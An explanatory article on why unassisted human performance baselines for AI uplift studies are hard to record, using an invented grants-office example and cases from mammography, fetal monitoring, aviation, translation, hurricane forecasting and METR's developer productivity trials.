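# Recording How Well People Judge Without AI Before AI Assistance Becomes Universal

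## What is an unassisted baseline, and why can it not always be measured later?

An unassisted baseline is a measurement of how well people do a defined task without a particular AI tool. Researchers and employers compare it with the performance of people who have the tool. It is central to what AI policy researchers call human uplift studies, which are experiments, usually randomised, that estimate how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had experience of running such studies, on subjects ranging from biological weapons risk to software engineering and medicine. Whether a tool is worth its cost to a business depends on the same comparison.

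An organisation can measure unassisted work fairly easily while few people use an AI tool. Once everyone uses it, the people, the work and the surrounding software may all have changed, so a test without the tool may not give the same result as it would have earlier.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, includes a hypothetical case in which an AI system helps to check applications for grant funding. In a version of that case with invented details, forty caseworkers check applications for breaches of the scheme's rules. The office gives all forty a tool that flags likely faults in each application. A year later, the finance director asks whether the licence is worth renewing. The manager can report how many applications the staff now check in a week and how many errors the auditors find, but not how the same forty people would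 have done over that year without the tool, because nobody in the office worked without it.

Real companies struggle with the director's question too. *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off*, an article in The Information, described the measurement of returns on AI as "often uncertain, confusing or incomplete", and attributed this to the time returns take to show in a company's accounts. The grants office has a further problem that waiting will not solve. Its manager could switch the tool off for a week and test the staff, but the test would measure how people perform when they have just lost a tool they are used to, which is not what the director wants to measure.

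### Four quantities

Suppose that in February the office had instead given the tool to twenty caseworkers chosen at random and left the other twenty without it for a year. Suppose it also had a test of 100 applications for which senior staff had already agreed on the right decision. Each group's score is the average number of applications its caseworkers decide correctly.

| Symbol | Quantity | Whom the office tests, and when | Invented score |
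|---|---|---|---|
| U₀ | Unassisted performance before exposure (the pre-exposure baseline) | The twenty future users, just before they get the tool | 70 |
| A | Assisted performance | The same twenty a year later, using the tool | 84 |
| U₁ | Unassisted performance after exposure (withdrawal performance) | The same twenty in the same month, with the tool switched off | 66 |
| C | Performance of a concurrent control | The twenty who never had the tool, in that same month | 74 |

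The tool's effect is A − C, or 84 − 74 = 10 points, because both groups worked through the same year under the same rules and only one had the tool.

If the tool went down, the users' performance would immediately drop by A − U₁, or 18 points. This figure is useful for contingency planning but wrong for the finance director, because part of the drop comes from skill that the users lost, or failed to gain, during their year with the tool.

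That change in skill is U₁ − C, or −8 points. An office with no control group would have to use U₁ − U₀, which is −4. It would miss half of the shortfall, because the caseworkers without the tool improved by four points over the year and the users presumably would have too.

The three figures fit together:

A − C = (A − U₁) + (U₁ − C), or 10 = 18 − 8.

The gain from having the tool is how much it improves its users' scores while they use it, minus the effect of any skill they lost or never developed because of it. The two can cancel out. If the users had scored 74 with the tool and 56 without it, switching it off would still lower their score by 18 points, even though the office was doing no better with the tool than if it had never bought it.

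*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses a similar notation, in which K₀ and K₁ are unassisted capability before and after a period of AI use and Y is immediate output. Fan also reviews trials in which assisted and unassisted performance moved in opposite directions. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly a thousand high-school students a basic GPT-4 tutor for mathematics practice. These students did 48% better than a control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable deficit on the exam. In a trial with 211 students, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The participants in these trials were students still learning the skill, and an experienced caseworker may respond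 differently. But the trials show that U₁ − C can be negative, close to zero or positive, and that nobody can infer its sign from the assisted scores.

If unassisted skill after a year with the tool is the same as it would have been without it, then U₁ equals C, and the manager can learn as much by switching the tool off later as from a control group. But the office cannot confirm that U₁ equals C without measuring C, and it cannot make even a rough check without U₀.

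All four scores also depend on what "without the tool" means. The control caseworkers still have a search engine and a spreadsheet. Paskov and colleagues found that studies vary widely in what they give the control group. Some allow only basic internet search or software without AI, while others provide human experts or alternative programs. The tool's ten-point effect is measured against a search engine and a spreadsheet, so it might be smaller in an office that already had good checking software.

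### Two meanings of "baseline"

People use "baseline" for both U₀ and C, which causes confusion. The UK government's guidance uses it for information that evaluators collect before a rollout starts. Other writers use it for the group without AI. Gipiškis and colleagues list both meanings in the glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) and warn that they are not equivalent, because measuring the same people beforehand does not replace a randomised control group and does not by itself support a causal claim. Paskov and colleagues add a third meaning, a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time.

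In the invented figures, an office with only the earlier measurement, U₀, to compare with A would report an improvement of 84 − 70 = 14 points and credit all of it to the tool, although four of those points would have come without it. Perhaps the scheme introduced a clearer application form in June, or the staff got better with another year's practice. Taking the same test twice can also raise scores, because people remember its format. And if the office had picked its weakest caseworkers to receive the tool, some of them would have scored closer to the average the second time anyway, since an unusually low score is partly bad luck.

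For these reasons, the UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* classes before-and-after designs with no comparison group among the weaker designs, and expects them to give the lowest level of confidence that a policy caused a change. The government makes an exception for the rare case where the policy is the only plausible explanation. Some AI tools may come close to that exception, for instance where a job that took a day now takes a minute and nothing else has changed, but most effects that managers argue about are much smaller.

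An earlier measurement is still useful because it shows how much the controls have changed and lets evaluators adjust for differences that existed between groups before the tool arrived.

### Randomisation and confounding

A control group removes the effect of the clearer form and the extra year's practice, because the controls had those too. But who ends up in the control group can bias the comparison.

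If the office had given the tool to whoever asked for it, the keen half of the staff would probably have volunteered, and keen caseworkers may well be better at checking applications anyway. Suppose the volunteers would have scored 78 without the tool and score 88 with it, while their colleagues, who don't have it, score 70. A manager who compares the two groups finds a difference of 18 points, but only 10 are due to the tool. The other 8 are due to confounding, because keenness affects both who has the tool and how well they do. Measuring more people would not remove this bias, since a larger office would show the same misleading gap with greater precision. Gipiškis and colleagues regard the bias from voluntary adoption as severe and recommend random assignment wherever it is feasible.

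Random assignment, or randomisation, means that a lottery decides who gets the tool. No trait then influences who gets it, whether keenness, age, experience, eyesight or something nobody thought to measure. The two groups start out alike on average, so evaluators can attribute a later difference between them to the tool, within the limits of chance. With only twenty people in each group, those limits are wide, and luck may put more of the strong readers in one group. If the office records a pre-exposure baseline by testing everyone before the lottery, it can balance the groups on their scores or correct for an imbalance afterwards, and it needs fewer people to detect a given effect.

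The lottery makes the groups comparable only at the start. Control staff may later hear about the tool from colleagues and quietly start using it, which researchers call contamination. If half of the control group did so and scored 84 like the official users, the group's average would rise from 74 to 79 and the apparent effect would fall from 10 points to 5. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group usually cannot get the drug. Control staff who resent not having the tool may also put in less effort, which exaggerates its effect, and others may work harder to prove a point, which hides some of it.

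A lottery can also come too late. Suppose the office that gave the tool to all forty people draws lots a year later and takes it away from twenty of them. The groups are comparable, so the experiment gives a sound causal estimate of what happens when experienced users lose the tool. But the twenty without it score 66, whereas people who had never used it would have scored 74. The experiment yields 18 points, A − U₁, and careful statistics cannot turn that into A − C, because estimating A − C requires people whose skills the tool has not yet affected.

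### How a baseline disappears

Such people become scarce, and other parts of the comparison wear away as well. There are five main ways in which this happens.

People change as they learn to work with the tool and get less practice without it. The evidence on lasting loss of skill is thin, though endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in a smaller share of unassisted colonoscopies after AI came into routine use. That result is a before-and-after comparison, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists several other possible explanations for it.

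Measuring unassisted work also requires people who are willing to do it, and some refuse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reported a marked rise in software developers who decline to join its study because they do not want to work without AI. Those who still agree may differ from those who decline, and the resulting selection bias is hard to correct when there are no scores for the people who declined.

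AI assistance can change the task itself. Once caseworkers have a tool that reads quickly, the office may ask applicants for longer documents, or have staff write a reasoned report on each case where they used to tick a box. An unassisted score on the old task is then a poor guide to unassisted performance on the new one. Some AI-assisted activities have no earlier version, and for those, according to the UK government's guidance, it may be hard to identify what baseline information, if any, is relevant.

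Ordinary software is also acquiring AI features. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, that a control group with only a search engine may now get AI help through the search results or read web pages written by AI. Some evaluators therefore try to limit the control group to the online resources available in 2023. What counts as AI shifts too, as an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed: "it used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI". Another expert compared the shift to the boiling frog, since a baseline that rises slightly each year can hide a large change in what people and tools achieve together.

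Finally, organisations do not keep the records needed to establish a baseline later. Digital tools can go live within days, which leaves little time to design a measurement, and work that rests on judgement often has no agreed score. The UK government advises departments to document precisely what business as usual consists of before they introduce AI. The tool's logs cannot fill the gap afterwards because, as Fan observes, usage data cover tasks, interactions and outputs, but not whether users could do the work alone. In the grants office, those logs begin in February. Case system records from before then show the final decision on each application, but not how long the check took, who did it or which faults they missed.

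## Which fields lost their baselines to earlier automation?

Computers were helping radiologists, pilots, translators and weather forecasters decades before today's AI tools. Researchers in each field later tried to work out how well people did without that help, and some had much better evidence than others.

A field can lose its record of unaided work, the skill to do that work, or both. It has no usable record if nobody measured unaided work while it was common, or if nobody can tell which of the surviving work people did unaided. Losing the skill means that people can no longer do the work as well without the machine. If they still have the skill, the field can test them to make a new record. Even after the skill is gone, the field can still compare today's assisted work with any old results, as long as the task has stayed much the same. Claims that a field has lost its record or its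 skill usually go further than the evidence.

### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

A screening mammogram is an X-ray that radiologists check for early signs of breast cancer. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist then decides whether any of them needs a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998 after promising results on prepared sets of mammograms, in which cancer is far more common than among women who come for screening.

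Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread after Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, raised what it paid for CAD in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman et al., 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, and by 2015 the extra fees came to more than $400 million a year.

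Studies on prepared images could not show whether computer-aided detection (CAD) was worth the money. In ordinary screening, radiologists find cancer in only four or five of every thousand women. Lehman and colleagues calculate that CAD would reveal at most one more cancer per thousand women, and that radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

American researchers had a record of unaided mammogram reading. A federally funded consortium was already linking mammography registries to cancer registries, which showed which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year of screening. Seven of 43 clinics in three states adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. Using 429,345 mammograms from all 43 clinics, researchers compared results at those seven before and after adoption with results at the 36 that never had CAD.

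| Measure | 36 clinics without CAD | Seven adopters, before CAD | Seven adopters, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that radiologists flagged) | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom they cleared) | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Share of mammograms leading to a recall | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
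| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

With CAD, the seven clinics recalled more women and did a fifth more biopsies, but found hardly any more cancers. Their recall rate had been below that of the other clinics and rose well above it, so a return to the average cannot explain the whole change. The rise in sensitivity may be due to chance, because only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer. The researchers estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to determine whether CAD affects sensitivity.

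The clinics had decided for themselves whether to buy CAD, so other differences between them could have confounded the comparison. Women at the 36 clinics without CAD were older and had denser breasts, and the radiologists there had more experience. Specificity was still lower with CAD after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

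Supporters of CAD objected that radiologists had read only 7% of the mammograms with CAD, and that different radiologists had done the reading with and without it, according to *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. A year later Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, published a rebuttal in which CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. But Lehman and colleagues list Gromet's study among those with historical controls, meaning that the unaided results came from an earlier period, so critics could question its baseline too.

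Lehman and colleagues studied many more CAD readings. In their sample, 271 radiologists read 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women either way. The results stayed the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

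The two groups of women still differed. About 83% of the mammograms read with CAD came from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, age and the time since a woman's last mammogram, but could not adjust for the radiologists' experience.

They therefore looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. This group caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. But half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so many of the unaided readings came from people used to having it. The comparison is therefore closer to what the grants office example calls A − U₁, the immediate loss when a tool goes down, than to A − C, the effect of having the tool at all.

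This flaw would normally bias the comparison in the tool's favor. If reliance on CAD had made the radiologists worse at detecting cancer on their own, their unaided scores would have been too low. Yet CAD still looked worse than unaided reading. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup, and radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult images. Still, there is no evidence in the figures that these radiologists had become poor at reading without it.

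US breast screening therefore kept a usable record and shows no clear loss of skill. But it lost an early chance to run a randomised trial of one radiologist with CAD against one without it, which was the choice American clinics faced. By 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in the consortium's data were digital images read with CAD, and a trial would have had to take the software away from clinics that were paid to use it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomised 31,057 women in Britain, but it tested instead whether one reader with CAD could match two readers.

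### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

Swedish researchers ran a large randomised trial of a newer AI system before such systems had spread as CAD had in America. Between April 2021 and December 2022 they assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European programmes. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images, and radiologists were instructed to read each image before turning the marks on.

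Contamination was tiny because the software analysed images from only 30 women in the control group, whom the system had randomised again when they came back for a repeat picture.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, also gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, when the rates were 6.1 and 5.1 per thousand and the difference could still have been due to chance. If the researchers had given everyone AI at that point, they would have known only that detection had not fallen.

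Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round of screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet in January 2026, gives the full results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

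ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the fall in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. But the counts behind that figure are 82 and 93, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse, and the trial met that standard. It did not establish that AI lowers the rate.

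Each woman was in only one group, but the same sixteen radiologists read mammograms for both. Before every session, each radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. This kept the readers in the two groups alike, but it also meant that the control group's readers were using AI in their other sessions. If regular use of AI had dulled or sharpened their own reading, the change would have affected both groups, and the trial could not have detected it. The trial had a proper concurrent control for the women but no baseline for the radiologists from before they used AI, so it cannot show whether AI changes how well they read alone.

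In mammography screening, it also matters what AI is compared with. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, covers eight studies that compared cancer detection in AI-supported and standard reading. Only three were randomised or paired prospective trials. In a trial in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. In another trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was no worse. The reviewers calculated an average across the three trials but advised against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

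### Fetal heart monitoring

For more than a century, doctors and midwives checked on a baby during labour by listening to its heartbeat at intervals, a practice called intermittent auscultation. Electronic fetal monitors record the heart rate continuously, usually together with the mother's contractions. Advocates expected the monitors to prevent deaths and disabilities by warning staff early that a baby was short of oxygen.

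Thacker (1989), in *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice on the Diffusion*, traces how quickly American hospitals adopted electronic fetal monitors. The monitors were spreading fast by 1969. In a 1976 survey, 278 of 279 hospital programmes that trained obstetricians used them. Hospitals used them in about 48% of US births by 1980 and about 85% in 2002. The monitors were easy to learn, many hospitals charged a separate fee for them, and obstetricians feared that patients would sue if they weren't used.

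Doctors did not run randomised trials of fetal monitoring first, because they thought it unethical to deny a control group the expected benefits. Early studies compared monitored births with births from other periods and reported lower death rates with monitoring. According to Contemporary OB/GYN, a magazine for obstetricians, critics pointed out that newborn care was improving over the same years and death rates were falling anyway. A hospital that bought monitors in 1972 would probably have seen fewer deaths by 1976 even if it had never used them.

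The first randomised trials of electronic fetal monitoring appeared in 1976, and researchers had completed nine by 1987. All nine found more caesarean deliveries among the monitored women, and no significant reduction in deaths. The trials were still possible because enough staff knew how to listen for a heartbeat and hospitals could limit access to the machines. A study in Dallas, for example, compared monitoring every labour with monitoring only some, across 34,995 pregnancies.

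Cochrane's 2017 review, *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Continuous monitoring halved the rate of newborn seizures compared with auscultation, though only about one baby in 500 had them. Caesareans were 63% more common with continuous monitoring, but the reviewers rate that evidence as low quality.

The trials were too small to show whether monitoring affects the number of deaths. About one baby in 300 died during or shortly after labour, so even with 33,513 women in the comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% fewer deaths with monitoring to 23% more. The effect on cerebral palsy is even less certain. Only two trials measured it, and the interval runs from slightly fewer cases with monitoring to more than three times as many.

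The evidence is also old. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and the reviewers found no new ones when they searched again in 2016. In the largest, from 1985, each woman had her own member of staff throughout labour. Auscultation may work less well on a ward where one midwife looks after several women at once. Cochrane also notes that caesarean rates and one-to-one support have changed since the trials. The trials therefore record how births went without continuous monitoring several decades ago, which may be a poor guide to how they would go now.

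Thacker reports that newly certified obstetricians were uncomfortable with auscultation because they had had little experience of it in training. Older doctors already knew the method and could go back to it. Auscultation did survive in practice, and in 1988 a committee of the main professional body for American obstetricians proposed that it should count as acceptable even in high-risk pregnancies.

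Obstetrics, then, mainly lost the chance to act on the answer. By the time randomised evidence arrived, "the practice had become entrenched", according to the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests in medicine. Hospitals went on buying and using the monitors.

More of the record may still be lost. The babies in the trials are now adults, and following them up might show whether preventing a seizure at birth affects people later in life. The Cochrane reviewers urge researchers to collect that information while the medical records still exist.

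### Manual flying

In aviation, the worry is mainly about automation's effect on pilots' skill. Pilots of modern airliners usually take off manually, then switch to the autopilot, which they program and supervise for most of the flight. In July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines jet approaching San Francisco wrongly assumed that the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed. The aircraft came in too low and too slow and hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

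In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), the US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, had no adequate process for assessing how well pilots monitor automation and fly by hand. The agency was also poorly placed to find out how often airline pilots flew by hand. It therefore lacked a good record of either the skill or the practice that maintains it.

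Researchers can still measure manual flying skill because a simulator lets them switch off the automation without endangering anyone. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

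A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), gives more cause for concern about manual handling itself. In it, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did.

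Neither study had scores for the same pilots from before they moved to highly automated aircraft. Both measured withdrawal performance, U₁. The comparison between long-haul and short-haul pilots suggests that practice matters, but the two groups may differ in other ways because airlines and pilots do not choose routes at random. Short-haul pilots also use autopilots, so they are not an unassisted comparison group. The evidence supports a partial loss of skill, greater in some tasks than in others. It cannot show how much skill pilots as a profession have lost since they flew most of each route themselves.

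In January 2013, six months before the San Francisco crash, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, to keep the skill in use. Such a policy also slows the loss of the baseline, because researchers can compare pilots who regularly fly by hand with those who do not.

### Translation

People still translate without machines, and archives hold centuries of translations from before computers. The difficulty is knowing whether a new translation described as "human" was made without a machine.

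Developers of machine translation need human translations to test their systems against. Each year, teams enter systems in the shared tasks of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and the organisers obtain reference translations of the test documents from professional agencies. Evaluators treat these references as examples of what a competent person would write. But many translators now start from machine output and correct it, which they call post-editing, and this makes the result unsuitable as a sample of unaided translation.

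Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-Edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, investigated whether the Czech reference translation from the 2020 competition was edited machine output. They used BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many short sequences of words it shares with a reference. Two systems of similar quality should get similar scores against an independent reference, so a much higher score for one suggests that the reference began as its output. They also compared the scores with those from a different translator's reference. Both checks raised suspicion, and the researchers then found sentences that confirmed it, including errors that the translator had carried over from the machine.

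Suppose, for example, that system A translates a sentence as "The minister rejected the proposal" and system B translates it as "The minister turned the proposal down". Both are correct. If the agency's translator started with A's version and found nothing to change, A matches the reference exactly and B does not. Across thousands of sentences, A will score higher than B even if readers would find them equally good. Improving A could even lower its score, if its new translations differ more from the draft the translator started with.

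The error can also distort comparisons between machines and people. When evaluators rate a post-edited reference alongside machine translations, the "human" score partly reflects the machine. If the translator changed little, the two scores will be close, and someone could conclude that the machine had reached human quality. If the translator corrected the output well, the score measures what a person can do with a machine's help, which is A in the grants office's notation but is labeled C.

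This contamination damages the record but leaves the skill largely in place. Agencies can still commission translations done without machine translation, but they need more than the translator's word that none was used. Independent reference translations from several translators help, because one that is unusually close to a particular system's output then stands out. Older translations are less likely to be contaminated, but a system may have been trained on them, and they do not cover this year's news.

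### Hurricane forecasting

Weather forecasters have the best record of the five fields, but it covers assisted work. The US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts Atlantic hurricanes, has scored its own predictions for more than half a century. After a storm, it works out where the centre was at six-hour intervals and measures how far off the forecast was. The average error in three-day forecasts has fallen from more than 300 miles in the 1970s to roughly 100 in recent years.

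Forecasters were already using computer models in the early years of that series, and the models, satellites and other observations have all improved since. The fall in error therefore shows how well forecasters and their tools have done together, not that forecasters' own judgment has improved.

The Hurricane Center adds a comparator that contains no human judgement. A simple statistical model, known as CLIPER, predicts a storm's path from its recent movement and from the paths of past storms, without any information about the current state of the surrounding atmosphere. Its errors indicate how difficult a season's storms were. Forecasters express their skill as a percentage improvement on it:

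skill = 100 × (CLIPER error − forecast error) / CLIPER error.

If CLIPER's average error is 250 miles and the official forecast's is 100, the official forecast's skill is 60%. In a season with more erratic storms, those errors might rise to 300 and 120 miles. The forecasters' error would be a fifth higher, but their skill would still be 60%. The grants office had no similar benchmark, so it could not tell whether its caseworkers had improved or the applications had become easier.

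The centre also keeps each model's forecasts. If the best model misses by 105 miles and the official forecast by 100 for the same storms, the forecasters have beaten that model by five miles. Researchers can repeat the calculation each season, even when every forecaster uses every model, because they score the models separately.

AI models joined the forecasters' guidance in 2025, and researchers can score them against the official forecast in the same way. This fairly tests whether the models' predictions are more accurate than the published ones. But the forecasters may have consulted a model before they published, so the official forecast no longer shows what they would have predicted without it. If they follow the model closely, the two sets of errors will converge, and the official forecast may improve while the forecasters contribute less of their own judgement.

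## Why is it becoming hard to find people who will work without AI?

METR ran much the same experiment on software developers in early 2025 and again from August of that year, each time asking them to do about half of their tasks without AI. The developers mostly complied the first time, but the second time enough of them objected that METR did not trust the results.

### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. Choosing the tasks in advance matters because AI can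 raise cruder measures of output, such as lines of code, without anyone getting more done.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On 136 of them they could use any AI tools they liked, and on the other 110 they could use no generative AI. The researchers estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

Adjusted for task difficulty, completion times were 19% longer when developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

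That slowdown is out of date. It was measured with tools that are nearly two years old, among developers who knew their code unusually well. But the trial did show that experienced developers were then still willing to work without AI on half of their tasks. Many had little to give up, since before the trial only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used in it. Even then, Becker and colleagues warned that developers who relied heavily on AI might be less likely to take part, which could bias the results.

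### The second attempt

For the later experiment, METR brought back ten of the original developers, recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, and cut pay to $50 an hour. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
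| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference. METR called the data "an unreliable signal" of AI's effect on developers. It thought developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the figures were very weak evidence of how much more. It also thought the true saving was probably larger than the estimates, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing from the data.

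More developers refused to take part than before, even though METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves and asked them to give up AI on only about half of those tasks. One participant in the first trial, invited back for the second, was torn because they wanted to help but "I really like using AI!"

Others joined but held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had done this. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

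A few such tasks can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks to do, with these invented times:

| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight that the developer submits | 5 | 4.5 | 40 | 36 |
| Two that the developer withholds | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| All ten | | | 80 | 40 |

AI halves this developer's working time, but METR would measure only the eight submitted tasks and find a saving of 10%. With all ten tasks, it would find a saving of about 42%, not 50%, because its statistical method averages proportional changes across tasks. The coin flip cannot correct the error because the developer chooses which tasks to submit before it takes place.

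METR thinks the bias is limited because refusal and withholding affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But withholding a minority of tasks can still bias the result, as in the example, where the developer withholds only a fifth of them.

Some developers also submitted a task, learned that they had to do it without AI, and never finished it. One developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If three such tasks would take 4, 5 and 12 hours and the developer abandons the longest, the average falls from 7 hours to 4.5, making work without AI look faster than it is. Because developers abandon these tasks after random assignment, the finished AI and no-AI tasks are less comparable than the ones originally assigned. METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, but this helps only to the extent that their forecasts are accurate.

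When developers were allowed to use AI, their working time was hard to measure. Those who used agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, often started one and worked on something unrelated while it ran. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, the developer could record ten minutes or seventy. AI could therefore look faster or slower than it was. METR judged the time records and the unfinished tasks to be lesser problems than developers refusing to work without AI and withholding tasks.

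METR's view of the direction of bias assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. There is some reason to doubt this, because developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked the assumption against METR's published data. Across all developers, AI sped up work by 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the gap, and gave no margins of error.

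TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimated speedup to about 20%. TFD intended this as a high estimate, not a best guess. But the calculation assumes that the missing tasks are no more extreme than the ones developers submitted, and a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two may well be more extreme.

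### Did lower pay cause the refusals?

METR cut developers' pay while AI tools were improving, so it cannot separate the effects of the two changes from its data. Based on interviews and surveys, it concluded that developers refused to work without AI mainly because they expected more from it, but acknowledged that the lower pay probably contributed.

The pay cut could explain some of the withheld tasks as well as the refusals. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks would have spent 18 extra hours on each one assigned to the no-AI condition. METR would have paid $2,700 for those hours at the old rate and $900 at the new one, and a person could reasonably accept the first amount but not the second.

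Researchers with a larger budget can still record an unassisted baseline if low pay is the main reason people refuse. If the main reason is developers' reliance on AI, the price will keep rising as the tools improve, because developers will give up more for each hour they work without them. METR has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Randomly offering $50 to half of the recruits and $150 to the rest would show how much higher pay reduces refusals.

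METR also considered randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer withhold tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, but more people might refuse to join because they could have to work without AI for the whole study. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, gave everyone AI and compared a newer model with an older one.

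### AI use in groups that should be working without it

People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. Researchers have studied this most closely on crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do small jobs or answer surveys for pay. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers doing a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models.

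Xu and Malkin (2026) collected newer data for *A Penny for Your Prompts* by surveying 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They counted the people who seemed to have used AI to help write at least one answer. The share was over 80% on Mechanical Turk and under 10% on Prolific, a rival platform, so a researcher's choice of platform can greatly affect how many participants use AI. The two studies do not establish a trend, because giving opinions about drones is a different task from summarising.

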